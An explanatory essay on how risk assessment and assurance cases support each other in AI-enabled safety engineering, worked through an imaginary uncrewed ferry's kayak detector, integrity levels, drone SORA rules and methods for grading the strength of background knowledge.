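# How risk assessment and assurance support each other in AI system safety

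## What are risk assessment and assurance, and why might each need the other?

Engineers and regulators use risk assessment and assurance to decide whether a system is safe enough to operate. In a risk assessment, they identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and judge whether the risk is tolerable. Assurance gives people good reason to believe a specific claim about the system, for example that a train can stop within a certain distance. Both practices matured around machinery such as aircraft, reactors and oil platforms, and engineers now apply them to systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI).

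Risk assessment and assurance should be studied together because each depends on the other. A risk estimate relies on claims about the system, and assurance provides the reasons to believe them. Deciding which claims are worth proving, and how rigorously, requires first assessing the risk.

A small example helps with the terms. Suppose a city wants to run a passenger ferry with no crew across its harbour, where people paddle kayaks. Cameras and a neural network have to detect each kayak early enough for the ferry to turn or stop. (Engineers have studied a real autonomous ferry, but this one and all its numbers are imaginary.)

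### What risk is

Two engineering consultants, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, broke a risk analysis into three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each scenario $s_i$ gets a probability $p_i$ and a measure of damage $x_i$, and the risk is the whole list:

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

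One row for the ferry might be "the detector misses a kayak and the ferry runs it down", with a yearly probability and a consequence of one death. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the popular formula that risk is probability times consequence, because the product doesn't distinguish a rare catastrophe from a common small accident. For example, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a hundred deaths and a 1-in-10 chance of one death both come to 0.1 expected deaths, but few people would regard them as the same risk.

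They also separated risk from hazard. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as the ferry moving towards a kayak it has not detected. In their example, the ocean is the hazard, and the risk of crossing it is large in a rowboat but small in the liner Queen Elizabeth. Formally, the hazard is the list without the probabilities.

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general guidelines of the International Organization for Standardization, gives a second, much shorter definition of risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation from what people expected, so the definition also covers a ferry that attracts twice the expected passengers. Unlike the list of triplets, it makes explicit that risk depends on whose objectives are at stake. For example, the operator wants to keep a timetable and the kayaker wants to stay alive. The definition is inconveniently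 broad for safety work, so engineers usually restrict it to harm.

The third step is the important one for assurance. The glossary of the Society for Risk Analysis (2018), the field's learned society, includes a three-part description of risk, $(C', Q, K)$. $C'$ is the set of consequences that the analysts chose to consider, and $Q$ is a measure of the uncertainty about them, typically a probability. $K$ is the background knowledge behind both, meaning the data, models and assumptions, together with a judgement of its strength. Analysts might report the same yearly chance of hitting a kayak for two ferries, with one figure based on ten years of service and the other on a week of simulation. $C'$ and $Q$ are the same for both ferries, so only the difference in $K$ explains why a harbour master would treat them differently.

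Sometimes $K$ is so limited that analysts give up on $Q$. In work on autonomous ships published by the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), analysts expected many of the failures to start in software. They found the probability of such failures so hard to predict that they abandoned the classical definition of risk as a function of probability and consequence.

A definition of risk that fits all of this is the possible harmful consequences of an activity, together with the uncertainty about them. DNV's *Risk and safety* uses nearly the same wording. DNV is a Norwegian company that classifies ships and sells risk and assurance services, and its researchers wrote several of the works that connect the two.

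### Two kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty can be aleatory or epistemic. Aleatory uncertainty is variation in the world itself. For example, even with a perfect record of past Saturdays, we could not know exactly how many kayaks will cross the ferry's path next Saturday. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge. The detector has some miss rate at dusk, and if nobody has measured it, more trials would reduce the uncertainty.

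Kaplan and Garrick had a neat way of keeping the two apart. Toss a coin a great many times and it will land heads with some frequency $\phi$. A person who does not know $\phi$ can spread belief over its possible values with a probability density $p(\phi)$. The probability of heads on the next toss is then

$$P(\text{heads}) = \int_0^1 \phi \, p(\phi)\, d\phi$$

Suppose one person knows a coin is fair, and another knows nothing about it and spreads belief evenly over every chance of heads from 0 to 1. Both give heads a probability of 0.5, so you can't tell from that number alone how much either person knows about the coin.

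Kaplan and Garrick applied the same idea to risk. A risk curve plots how likely each level of damage or worse is, and people who are shown one often ask how confident the analyst is in it. This question mattered in 1981 because a review committee had faulted the Reactor Safety Study, a large American analysis of nuclear accidents published in 1975, mainly over the uncertainty of its curves. Kaplan and Garrick answered by replacing each $p_i$ with a probability distribution over the scenario's frequency, so that an analyst can report 90% confidence that the frequency lies below some value. This is an improvement, although the distribution still depends on data and a model that someone chose.

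### What assurance is

The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary standard *Systems and software engineering* (2025) defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Confidence is the degree of justified belief in a claim, and doubt is whatever is missing from full confidence. The word "justified" matters because confidence can also be just a feeling. Haugen (2025), in *Building Confidence*, points out that this feeling comes easily when information is coherent and easy to process, so the feeling is a poor basis for decisions about other people's safety.

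The standard defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a well-defined property. The claim must state limits on the property's value, how long the claim applies and under what conditions. "The ferry is good at seeing kayaks" is not a claim in this sense because it states none of these.

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a claim is true. When the claim is about safety, people call it a safety case. The standard asks for a "convincing and sound" argument, where soundness requires every premise to be true. That is a demanding condition for anything that has to work in a harbour, and real cases carry some leftover doubt. A small one for the ferry could look like this:

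- Claim: in this harbour, in moderate wind and over the next twelve months, the detector misses at most one in 10,000 of the kayaks in the ferry's path.
- First subclaim: in 30,000 trial encounters the detector missed no kayak.
- Second subclaim: the ferry in service has the same cameras and software as the ferry in the trials.
- Side claim: the trial encounters were independent of one another and resemble those the ferry will meet, so the trial result carries over to service.
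- Evidence: the trial logs and video for the first subclaim, and software build records for the second.
- Defeater: nearly all the trials took place in daylight.

The argument combines the subclaims to reach a conclusion, and the side claim is that this step is valid. The side claim is easy to leave out because the step often looks obvious to the writer. In *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024) take the strict view that without a stated justification for the step, the validity of the conclusion is undefined, however good the evidence for the subclaims.

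Good evidence also has to distinguish the claim from rival claims. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) makes this requirement central to its method for building assurance cases. A month of service without a collision supports the claim about the ferry, but an empty harbour could also explain it. The 30,000 trials without a miss are better evidence, because if the true miss rate were one in 10,000, a run that long without a miss would happen only about 5% of the time, and even less often with a higher miss rate.

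A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a claim or a step in an argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) divides defeaters by their target. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim, such as a log from a sister ship that shows frequent misses. An undercutting defeater only removes the reason for believing the claim. The daylight problem is an undercutting defeater because it leaves the miss rate at dusk unknown. It undermines the side claim but does not affect either subclaim.

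People who find a defeater must respond to it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) works through an example about the misuse of an AI model for cyber attacks, with the claim that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day. The developer can defeat the doubt in turn, mitigate it, or perhaps revise the system or the argument until only a residual doubt remains. If the doubt is significant and none of this works, the case has failed. For the ferry, the choices include running trials at dusk and limiting the claim to daylight service.

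### What the two terms leave out

Risk assessment is part of risk management. In ISO's scheme, it consists of identifying risks, analysing them and evaluating them against criteria. Acting on them is a separate step called treatment. Estimating how often the ferry would hit a kayak is assessment, and lowering its speed in summer is treatment. Many members of the Society for Risk Analysis, however, use "risk analysis" for the whole activity, including management and policy. Haugen similarly distinguishes assurance, which is purely a matter of knowledge, from risk management, which also intervenes in the world.

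Certification is a formal decision by an authority that a product or organisation meets a set of requirements. A certificate can serve as evidence in an assurance case, and for familiar technology it may be very good evidence, because the standard behind it is based on long industrial experience. Haugen doubts that this is true of AI. A new technology may have no established practice for a standard to reflect, and then compliance alone gives little reason to believe that the system is safe. Some standards are also not suitable for certification, and ISO states that its risk management guidelines cannot be used for it.

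### Where the two practices came from

Systematic risk methods grew out of accidents that nobody knew how to prevent. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) begins the industrial part of this history with steamboats. The first known steamboat boiler explosion happened in 1816, and by 1848 there had been 233 explosions and 2,562 deaths. Lawmakers made owners and captains responsible, but this changed little because neither group understood why boilers burst. Losses fell only after engineers worked out the mechanism, almost a century after the first explosions, and authorities enforced standards based on calculations.

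Aircraft and nuclear power stations could fail in too many ways for that approach, so engineers developed methods for searching systematically for possible failures. These include fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of smaller failures, and failure mode and effects analysis, which starts from each component and traces the effects of its failure. The Reactor Safety Study put probabilities on such scenarios for a whole technology, and Kaplan and Garrick wrote partly in reply to its critics.

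Assurance cases have a long history, but interest in them rose sharply after 1988, when explosions and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry called for the formal safety assessment to be presented in a "Safety Case", which would be updated regularly and redone after any major change of circumstances. This links assurance to risk assessment, since the purpose of the safety case is to present the assessment. Safety cases and similar methods later spread to medical devices, road vehicles and autonomous products.

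### Why each might need the other

Nothing in the ferry's assurance case explains why the limit is one miss in 10,000. That number has to come from a risk assessment. Say the ferry meets 200 kayaks in its path each year, and one missed kayak in ten ends in a collision because the paddler fails to get clear. Say also that the city will tolerate one collision in 500 years. The largest acceptable miss rate $m$ then follows:

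$$200 \times m \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{500} \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

Without this calculation, the engineers could have argued just as carefully for one miss in 100, or spent their trials on how well the ferry detects buoys. They know from the assessment that missed kayaks matter and how rare misses must be. It also helps them decide how rigorous the proof should be, and some industries formalise this by grading safety functions into integrity levels. The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard states the general principle that people demand stronger grounds for confidence in a system the more they depend on it.

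Risk assessment also depends on assurance. The estimate of one collision in 500 years is true only if the miss rate really is one in 10,000, and the assurance case is the only reason to think it is. If the defeater about dusk is correct, the detector misses one kayak in 100 at that time of day, when a fifth of the encounters happen. Those 40 encounters alone would produce 0.04 collisions a year, or one every 25 years. The risk assessment's answer would then be wrong by a factor of about twenty, even though its arithmetic was correct.

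Haugen connects risk and assurance through claims and uncertainty. Stakeholders' worries about losses become requirements on the system, which form the claims to be assured, and knowledge gained through assurance reduces epistemic uncertainty. He also separates system risk, the chance that operating the ferry hurts someone, from assurance risk, the chance of a bad decision due to weak knowledge. Assurance risk includes rejecting a true claim, for example by keeping a safe ferry in dock. His argument is conceptual and does not establish whether organisations that combine the two activities have fewer accidents.

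Some of this could be called risk assessment done properly. ISO already tells analysts to consider and document their assumptions, the quality of their information and the limits of their techniques. Kaplan and Garrick already include uncertainty in the risk itself, and a very good risk analyst would probably have asked about dusk. But the statistics would not have prompted the question. Given 30,000 clean daylight trials, the Kaplan–Garrick method produces a distribution for the miss rate concentrated near zero, and more daylight trials make it narrower. The error is in the assumption that the trials resemble the service. An assurance case has to state that assumption as a side claim, which others can then challenge.

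## What does a risk assessment give to an assurance case?

Engineers have to decide what to claim before they can build an assurance case. For safety claims, they base most of that decision on hazard analysis, the part of a risk assessment in which analysts list dangerous conditions and look for their causes.

### From a hazard to a claim

One hazard for the imaginary ferry is that it is moving towards a kayak it has not detected. The claim allowed one missed kayak in 10,000, but a kayak that the cameras detect only two metres from the bow is effectively missed, so the engineers need to know how early the cameras must detect it.

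Suppose the ferry travels at 3 metres per second and slows by 0.25 metres per second every second. It needs 12 seconds and 18 metres to stop. If the software takes two seconds to react, the ferry covers another 6 metres. A kayaker paddling towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 21 metres in those 14 seconds. With 5 metres of clearance, the distance is

$$18 + 6 + 21 + 5 = 50 \text{ metres}$$

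This gives a safety requirement that the detector must report any kayak in the ferry's path by the time it is 50 metres away. A kayak now counts as missed if the detector has not reported it by that distance, which someone can test. Adding the limit, period and conditions of the earlier claim turns the requirement into a more precise claim that the detector reports all but one in 10,000 of these kayaks from at least 50 metres away.

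The same sum produces claims about other parts of the ferry. The brakes must achieve that deceleration with a full load of passengers, and the software must react within two seconds. If either claim is false, 50 metres is too short, and good evidence about the detector won't prevent a collision. The sum also shows that halving the ferry's speed would reduce the distance it needs to about 25 metres, so if detection at 50 metres proves too hard, the engineers could slow the ferry down and defend an easier claim.

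Analysts also work backwards from the hazard to its causes, such as spray on the lens, low sun or a moored yacht that hides the kayak. Each cause needs a subclaim (for example, that the wiper keeps the lens clear) or becomes a possible defeater. If nobody lists low sun, the assurance case will probably omit it. McGeorge and Glomsrud worked in the same direction on a real autonomous ferry. They started with keeping a safe distance from obstacles and derived requirements for each component, though they expressed these as contracts between components.

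### How much proof a risk demands

Nobody has the resources to prove every claim about the ferry as thoroughly as the one about kayaks, and a claim about the timetable display hardly needs that much proof. Software safety engineers hold that confidence in a piece of software should be proportionate to its contribution to the risk. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) treats this proportionality as a long-established norm of assurance. Several industries apply it through integrity levels, grades that set how dependable a function must be and how rigorously developers must show that it is.

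IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, has four Safety Integrity Levels (SILs). Developers analyse the hazards, define a safety function for each risk that needs reducing, and assign the function a SIL. For a rarely needed function, such as an emergency shutdown, the SIL is defined by the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function fails when it is needed. For a function in frequent or constant use, the SIL is defined by the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

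| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |

The ferry meets 200 kayaks a year, far too often for the column on rare demands, so the hourly column applies. Using the wrong column is an easy mistake, and here it would give SIL 3 for a limit of one missed kayak in 10,000. That limit allows 0.02 misses a year, which over 4,000 hours of service is $5 \times 10^{-6}$ an hour, or SIL 1. The level is low because this city tolerates a collision every 500 years. If it tolerated only one in 500,000 years, the same function would need SIL 4. Railways use the same hourly bands for their top two levels. On the Copenhagen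 Metro, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the functions that control train speed and prevent conflicting routes are SIL 4, while door management is SIL 3.

These numbers suit hardware, because engineers can measure how often a valve or relay fails at random. Software fails because of mistakes in its design, and nobody can measure a rate like $10^{-9}$ an hour by testing. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes the established substitute for measurement, which is to use more rigorous techniques to meet a higher SIL. Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* explains that under IEC 61508, the SIL determines whether each development activity is highly recommended, recommended, neutral or advised against. Developers who skip a highly recommended activity must justify that to a safety assessor.

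DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, has five levels, from E for software whose failure has no safety effect to A for software whose failure could kill many people. Engineers assign the level based on a separate safety assessment of the aircraft system, and the level determines which objectives the software team has to meet.

In ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, the levels run from A to D, with D the most stringent. Analysts score each hazardous event for severity (1 to 3), exposure, or how often the situation arises (1 to 4), and how hard it is for the driver to control (1 to 3). *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) reproduces the grid that converts these scores into a level, which is equivalent to adding them up. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gets no level. Steering that locks at motorway speed would probably score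 10. A fault that matters only on icy roads scores lower for exposure in a car that rarely leaves a dry, sunny region. If exposure falls from 4 to 2, level D becomes level B.

Graydon finds that an integrity level relates to confidence in three ways. It expresses how much confidence people need in the safety of the whole system, and how much they need in each component. It also roughly indicates how much confidence the finished evidence deserves, because developers at that level had to produce certain kinds of evidence. The need for confidence follows from the possible harm. Most of the dispute over integrity levels is about whether the prescribed activities provide that confidence, which is an empirical question.

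### A drone and its parachute

European drone regulators grade the size of a safety gain separately from the proof of it. Operators whose flights are too risky for the simplest category can apply for permission using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published edition 2.5 in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). The previous edition remains valid, and the Finnish authority was accepting applications under both in January 2026, according to Traficom's *EASA has published the SORA 2.5 risk assessment methodology* (2026).

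In SORA, "integrity" means how much a mitigation reduces the risk, and "assurance" means how certain it is that the mitigation really does so. Each can be low, medium or high. The mitigation's "robustness" is the lower of the two:

$$\text{robustness} = \min(\text{integrity}, \text{assurance})$$

Suppose an operator wants to fly a drone three metres across, with a top speed of 35 metres per second, over a suburb of up to 5,000 people per square kilometre. The flight's ground risk class starts at 6. A parachute doesn't lower the class at low robustness, but lowers it by one at medium and two at high, and each step down represents roughly a tenfold reduction in risk. The final class, combined with the risk of hitting other aircraft, determines the operation's Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), from I to VI. The SAIL sets how robustly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives in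 areas such as maintenance, training and design. The table assumes airspace with few other aircraft, no mitigations besides the parachute, and training and procedures good enough for the robustness shown.

| Effect of the parachute | Proof | Robustness | Ground risk class | SAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No parachute | None | None | 6 | V |
| 99% less risk, opens automatically | A bare declaration | Low | 6 | V |
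| 90% less risk | The designer's tests and analysis | Medium | 5 | IV |
| 99% less risk, opens automatically | The designer's tests and analysis | Medium | 5 | IV |
| 99% less risk, opens automatically | EASA's own verification | High | 4 | III |

The last two rows describe the same parachute, so the operator gains a class and a lower SAIL purely from better proof. The lower SAIL also reduces what the operator must prove about the rest of the drone. At SAIL V the design needs a type certificate from EASA, and at SAIL IV it needs an EASA design verification report. At SAIL III, the national authority may accept the designer's own statement for most of the design, though EASA must still verify the parachute.

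Strong evidence can't make up for an ineffective mitigation, though. In the British version, the Civil Aviation Authority's *Annex B*, a mitigation that does not reduce the ground risk has an integrity of "None". Taking the minimum of integrity and assurance is still a blunt rule, because a parachute that removes 90% of the risk, with EASA's verification, gets the same credit as one that removes 99% on the designer's evidence.

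The parachute also changes the risk assessment, because a drone descends differently under a canopy and the operator has to recalculate the ground buffer around the flight area. EASA advises operators to agree on the SAIL with the authority before they assemble the full evidence, so that both sides know the required standard.

### Should the levels stay?

McGeorge and Glomsrud deliberately avoided integrity levels in their ferry work. Each level comes with a list of techniques, which people trust because those techniques worked on earlier systems. When technology and its uses change quickly, that experience may no longer be relevant, and a standard can preserve obsolete habits. They would instead assess each argument directly, by asking whether the knowledge behind it is strong (relevant and sufficient) and objective (people have guarded against bias and conflicts of interest). If it is both,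 they consider the work behind the argument rigorous enough.

*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports that the software part of IEC 61508 advises against AI at SIL 2 and above because AI may make software harder to understand, predict and verify. The advice is in the 2010 edition, which came out before deep learning became the main approach to image recognition. The concerns are still reasonable, but a blanket recommendation applies equally to a well-tested detector and a bad one. ISO 26262 does not mention AI, so its lack of similar advice is not an endorsement.

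Others have reached similar conclusions. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, argue that choosing safety measures by SIL can hardly be carried over to machine learning, and propose assurance cases instead. Johansson and Koopman (2022), in *Continuous Learning Approach to Safety Engineering*, call for stronger traceability between the practices that car safety standards require and actual safety outcomes. McGeorge and Glomsrud cite this second paper in support, but its remedy is milder. Johansson and Koopman want to use data from vehicles in service to find out which practices work, and want future standards, including ISO 26262, to incorporate this approach.

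McGeorge and Glomsrud work for DNV, which has a commercial interest in their view because it sells assurance and publishes a recommended practice for assessing arguments in the way they favour. DNV's *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* similarly argues that static compliance can't manage the risks of AI. This interest is a reason to look for support from outside DNV, though not to dismiss the argument.

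One reason to keep levels is that analysts assign them by treating the system as a black box and looking only at what happens if it fails, as *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) points out. The same method can therefore set the SIL for a system that contains a neural network, and only the rules for showing that the system meets it may need to differ. In Graydon's terms, McGeorge and Glomsrud's objection applies to the confidence that the listed techniques deliver, not to the confidence required. Their own method still needs some such requirement, because whether an argument is "sufficiently" strong depends on what is at stake.

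Levels also set the required strength of the argument early. If a team decides this only after finishing the argument, when the launch date is already booked, it will be tempted to conclude that the argument is strong enough.

A level need not require more than a neural network can achieve either, because levels apply to whole functions. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* explains that under ISO 26262 engineers can build a level D function from two sufficiently independent level B components. The ferry, for example, could combine its cameras with radar. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, however, argues that typical AI accuracy of 80–99% falls short of what railway SILs require. The gap may well be large, but accuracy is measured per image, while SILs limit dangerous failures per hour. A camera taking ten pictures a second has hundreds of chances to spot a kayak, but it may miss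 a dark kayak in all of them. The failure rate therefore depends on how strongly the errors are correlated.

There is little evidence from accidents to support either standards or safety cases. Johansson and Koopman complain that the link between standards and outcomes is weak. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) favour safety cases in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, but accept that the empirical evidence for their value is weak. Judging by the arguments alone, it makes sense to let risk determine how much confidence a function needs, and to drop fixed lists of techniques where nobody has enough experience to justify them.

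### The assessment as evidence

A finished risk assessment can become evidence in an assurance case. Suppose the ferry's assurance case includes the claim that the remaining risk to kayakers is tolerable, with the calculation of one collision in 500 years as evidence. The calculation supports the claim only if a side claim also holds, namely that the method suited this system and the analysts applied it properly.

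Failure mode and effects analysis, for instance, would probably find a broken camera. It could easily miss an accident in which every part works as designed. For example, the detector might report the kayak, but the route planner might classify it as a drifting log that will stay out of the way. McGeorge and Glomsrud warn that such failures are very hard to find without a model of which part controls what.

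A suitable method can still be applied wrongly. Graydon's survey includes several questions for judging any piece of safety evidence, such as how many faults people have already found in it, how competent its authors were and whether their tools were suitable. He also gives the example of an organisation that tracks its software versions poorly, so its engineers may have tested the wrong one. Risk analysts can make the same mistake by assessing an outdated version of a system.

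*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for US defence AI, takes some of this doubt into account. It gives every system the same top-level claim, that within its defined scope and throughout its life, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks. Anyone judging this claim must consider the known residual risks and "the risks related to the understanding of risks", and check both against operational requirements, policy and risk tolerance.

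The second part of the test matters because Kapusta and colleagues define risk only as a combination of severity and probability, which leaves out the background knowledge behind an estimate. Under the test, reviewers can still reject a low estimate that is based on too little data.

Kapusta and colleagues also describe how a system can pass several separate assessments that still leave a gap. A safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable, while a security team looks for familiar software vulnerabilities. Neither checks whether an attacker could alter an image so that the robot makes a dangerous move. Each assessment may be sound, but together they still don't support the claim that the robot is safe. A shared top-level claim should make the gap easier to see. However, the framework is only an outline. It leaves the choice of assessment methods to developers and sets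 no limits on acceptable risk, so the developers in each programme have to work out how to measure their own lack of understanding.

As Wolny and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider must identify and evaluate known and foreseeable risks, take measures against them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also put the system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, including risk management. For some products, an outside body carries out this assessment. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

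Wolny and colleagues found that, under the rules as they stood in 2025, AI that detects people near a machine could change risk class without any change in the danger to workers. The detector counts as high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment. Whether the product needs one can depend on whether there is a harmonised standard, a technical standard that gives manufacturers who follow it a legal presumption of compliance. The same detector on the same circular saw could therefore change class when such a standard is completed.

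They also found no structured argument, in either the AI Act or the EU's Machinery Regulation, for why a product that meets the requirements is safe. In assurance-case terms, the side claim is missing. A manufacturer could comply with every article and still have no stated reason to believe that the saw will stop before it reaches someone's hand. Wolny and colleagues suggest that manufacturers write a safety case to supply the missing argument.

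## What does assurance give to a risk assessment?

The estimate of one ferry collision in 500 years depends on how many kayaks the ferry meets, how often the detector misses one, and how often a paddler it misses gets out of the way. Assurance gives the city reasons to believe inputs like these, or sometimes to reject them.

### Every estimate depends on background knowledge

Flage and Aven's *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis* writes the probability of an event $A$ as $P(A \mid K)$, where $K is the analysts' background knowledge. In one example, analysts studying the risk of an explosion on an offshore oil and gas installation need the probability that a gas leak ignites, but they only have a crude model of how the gas spreads. Flage and Aven regard where the gas will go as uncertain, but not the resulting probability, because it expresses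 what the analysts believe given that model. They want analysts to report that the model is crude when they report the probability, because the number alone doesn't show this.

Kaplan and Garrick instead treated the true frequency as unknown and assigned probabilities to its possible values. Flage and Aven object that a true frequency requires imagining the same situation repeated endlessly, which makes the results hard to explain. Either approach can work for the ferry because kayak encounters do repeat, but both still depend on $K$.

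This dependence is awkward for decision makers. *Quality of Risk Assessment* distinguishes the conditional risk that analysts describe from the unconditional risk that decision makers need to address. The risk to a kayaker depends on the actual detector and harbour, whatever the analysts assumed about them.

### Six inputs that can be wrong

In *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) drew on published criticism, peer reviews and their industrial experience to catalogue the flaws that can undermine a quantitative risk assessment. Six kinds of input deserve particular attention.

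No test can prove that the list of hazards is complete. Rae and colleagues describe a study that compared hazard analyses for several chemical plants with the plants' accident and incident records over the following years. The analysts had missed a significant share of the hazards and did worst on management and design problems. For the ferry, useful assurance activities include searching incident records from similar vessels and having people who did not write the list review it, including someone who paddles in the harbour.

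Failure data may not fit the system being assessed. Industry-wide records give a larger sample than local records but are less relevant, and Rae and colleagues warn that favouring either can be a mistake. If the failure rate for the ferry's thrusters comes from ships on the open sea, someone needs to check that the parts and their use are comparable. The operator can then compare the rate with its own maintenance records.

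Models can be badly wrong when analysts treat connected events as independent. Rae and colleagues saw an estimate of $10^{-72}$ for the failure of a mechanical containment system, because the analysts had assumed that its twelve restraining bolts would fail independently. Twelve independent failures, each with a one-in-a-million chance, would give that number, but a single bad batch of steel could weaken every bolt. Assurance here means comparing the model's predictions with trials, checking that the model suits the situation, and looking for causes that could make several parts fail at once.

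Expert judgement varies more than a single report would suggest. In benchmark exercises that Rae and colleagues reviewed, several teams used the same source data to estimate the likelihood of civilian deaths from a gas release. Their answers commonly differed by a factor of more than 1,000, and sometimes by a factor of a million. The teams could choose their own methods, so some of the variation may not reflect disagreement about the facts. A second, independent assessment would expose such differences, and asking the experts to record their reasons would help others find the cause.

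Assumptions about use and surroundings can also be wrong. The designers of the Fukushima nuclear plant planned for a tsunami of 5.7 metres. Modelling had suggested that 15.7 metres was credible, and a 14-metre wave caused the 2011 accident. For the harbour ferry, somebody has to check the assumptions about traffic by counting the kayaks, both before the ferry opens and while it is running.

Finally, a risk assessment may rely on a safeguard that doesn't work or doesn't exist. Rae and colleagues describe a report that listed a hazard as acceptable because of a mitigation and referred readers to another section for details. According to that section, engineers had abandoned the mitigation because of technical problems. A reviewer who traces each safeguard to test results from the installed system should catch this.

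There is limited evidence on how well expert review finds errors in risk assessments. Rae and colleagues still recommend it, because a risk assessment has no built-in check for mistakes. The operating record also does little to test estimates for rare accidents, since forty years without an accident is negligible evidence for an estimate of one in a million years.

### Grading the knowledge

In 2009, Flage and Aven proposed criteria for judging whether the uncertainty in the background knowledge is minor, moderate or significant. Flage, Aven and colleagues later restated these levels as strong, medium and weak knowledge in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*.

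| | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenomena and models | Well understood, and the models are accurate enough | Well understood, but the models are crude | Poorly understood, or the models are missing or predict badly |
| Data | Much reliable data | Some reliable data | No data, or unreliable data |
| Assumptions | Very reasonable | In between | Strong simplifications |
| Experts | Broad agreement | In between | Lack of agreement |
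| Rule | All four must hold | Anything between strong and weak | One is enough |

Analysts also judge how sensitive the conclusion is to each uncertain factor. The sensitivity is significant if a small change in the number of kayaks would push the ferry over the city's limit. If only an unrealistically large number would do so, weak knowledge about kayak numbers hardly matters.

Goerlandt and Reniers point out in *Evidence assessment schemes for semi-quantitative risk analyses* (2017) that the original rules overlap. Suppose the experts agree and the assumptions are reasonable, but there are no data and the models predict poorly. One assessor could rate this case weak, since one bad condition is enough, and another could rate it moderate, since it lies between the extremes. Flage and Aven responded in 2017 by rating the four aspects separately and basing the overall grade on the worst one.

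This removes the overlap but makes the scheme very strict. There are 81 ways to rate four aspects on three levels, and 65 of them include at least one weak rating. Goerlandt and Reniers also found that, oddly, if an analyst with good data, reasonable assumptions and agreement among experts added a crude model as an extra check, the overall grade would fall from strong to weak.

Averaging has the opposite problem. Bani-Mustafa, Flage and colleagues, in *An extended method for evaluating assumptions deviations in quantitative risk assessment*, score each aspect from 1 to 3, add a fifth for the competence of the experts, and take a weighted average. Data get a weight of only 0.13. If the ferry scored 1 for data and 3 for everything else, the average would be

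$$0.13 \times 1 + 0.87 \times 3 = 2.74$$

Anything above 2.3 counts as strong, so a good overall grade would hide the complete lack of trials at dusk. It is probably better to report the separate ratings with their reasons, as Goerlandt and Reniers did in their earlier scheme.

### Treating an assumption as a risk

Analysts can also ask what would happen if a particular assumption turned out to be false. Aven introduced the term "assumption deviation risk" for this in 2013. *Incorporating assumption deviation risk in quantitative risk assessments* (Khorsandi and Aven, 2017) gives a method for including it in an ordinary assessment.

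Flage and colleagues give the example of a process plant where the analysts assumed that leaking gas would ignite immediately. The analysts report the expected deaths as $E[X \mid T=0]$, where $X$ is the number of deaths and $T$ is the time to ignition in seconds. They should also work out $E[X \mid T=30]$, and consider how likely such a delay is and how well they can support their answers. This treats the false assumption as a small scenario with its own likelihood, consequence and strength of knowledge.

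Bani-Mustafa and colleagues add a test of whether the deviation would change the decision. For the ferry, suppose better trials support a miss rate of one in 20,000. The estimate is then 0.001 collisions a year, half the city's limit of 0.002. The analysts have assumed that one missed paddler in ten fails to get clear. That share could double before the ferry broke the limit, so the margin is 100%. Now a shop starts renting kayaks to beginners, and experts believe that three in ten of them would fail to get clear. The amount of deviation is

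$$D = \frac{0.3 - 0.1}{0.1} = 200\%$$

This exceeds the margin, so the assumption could be critical even though the detector is better than before. How critical it is depends on how likely the experts think the deviation is and how much they know about beginners. The city could ask the shop for its customer numbers and watch some beginners in the harbour.

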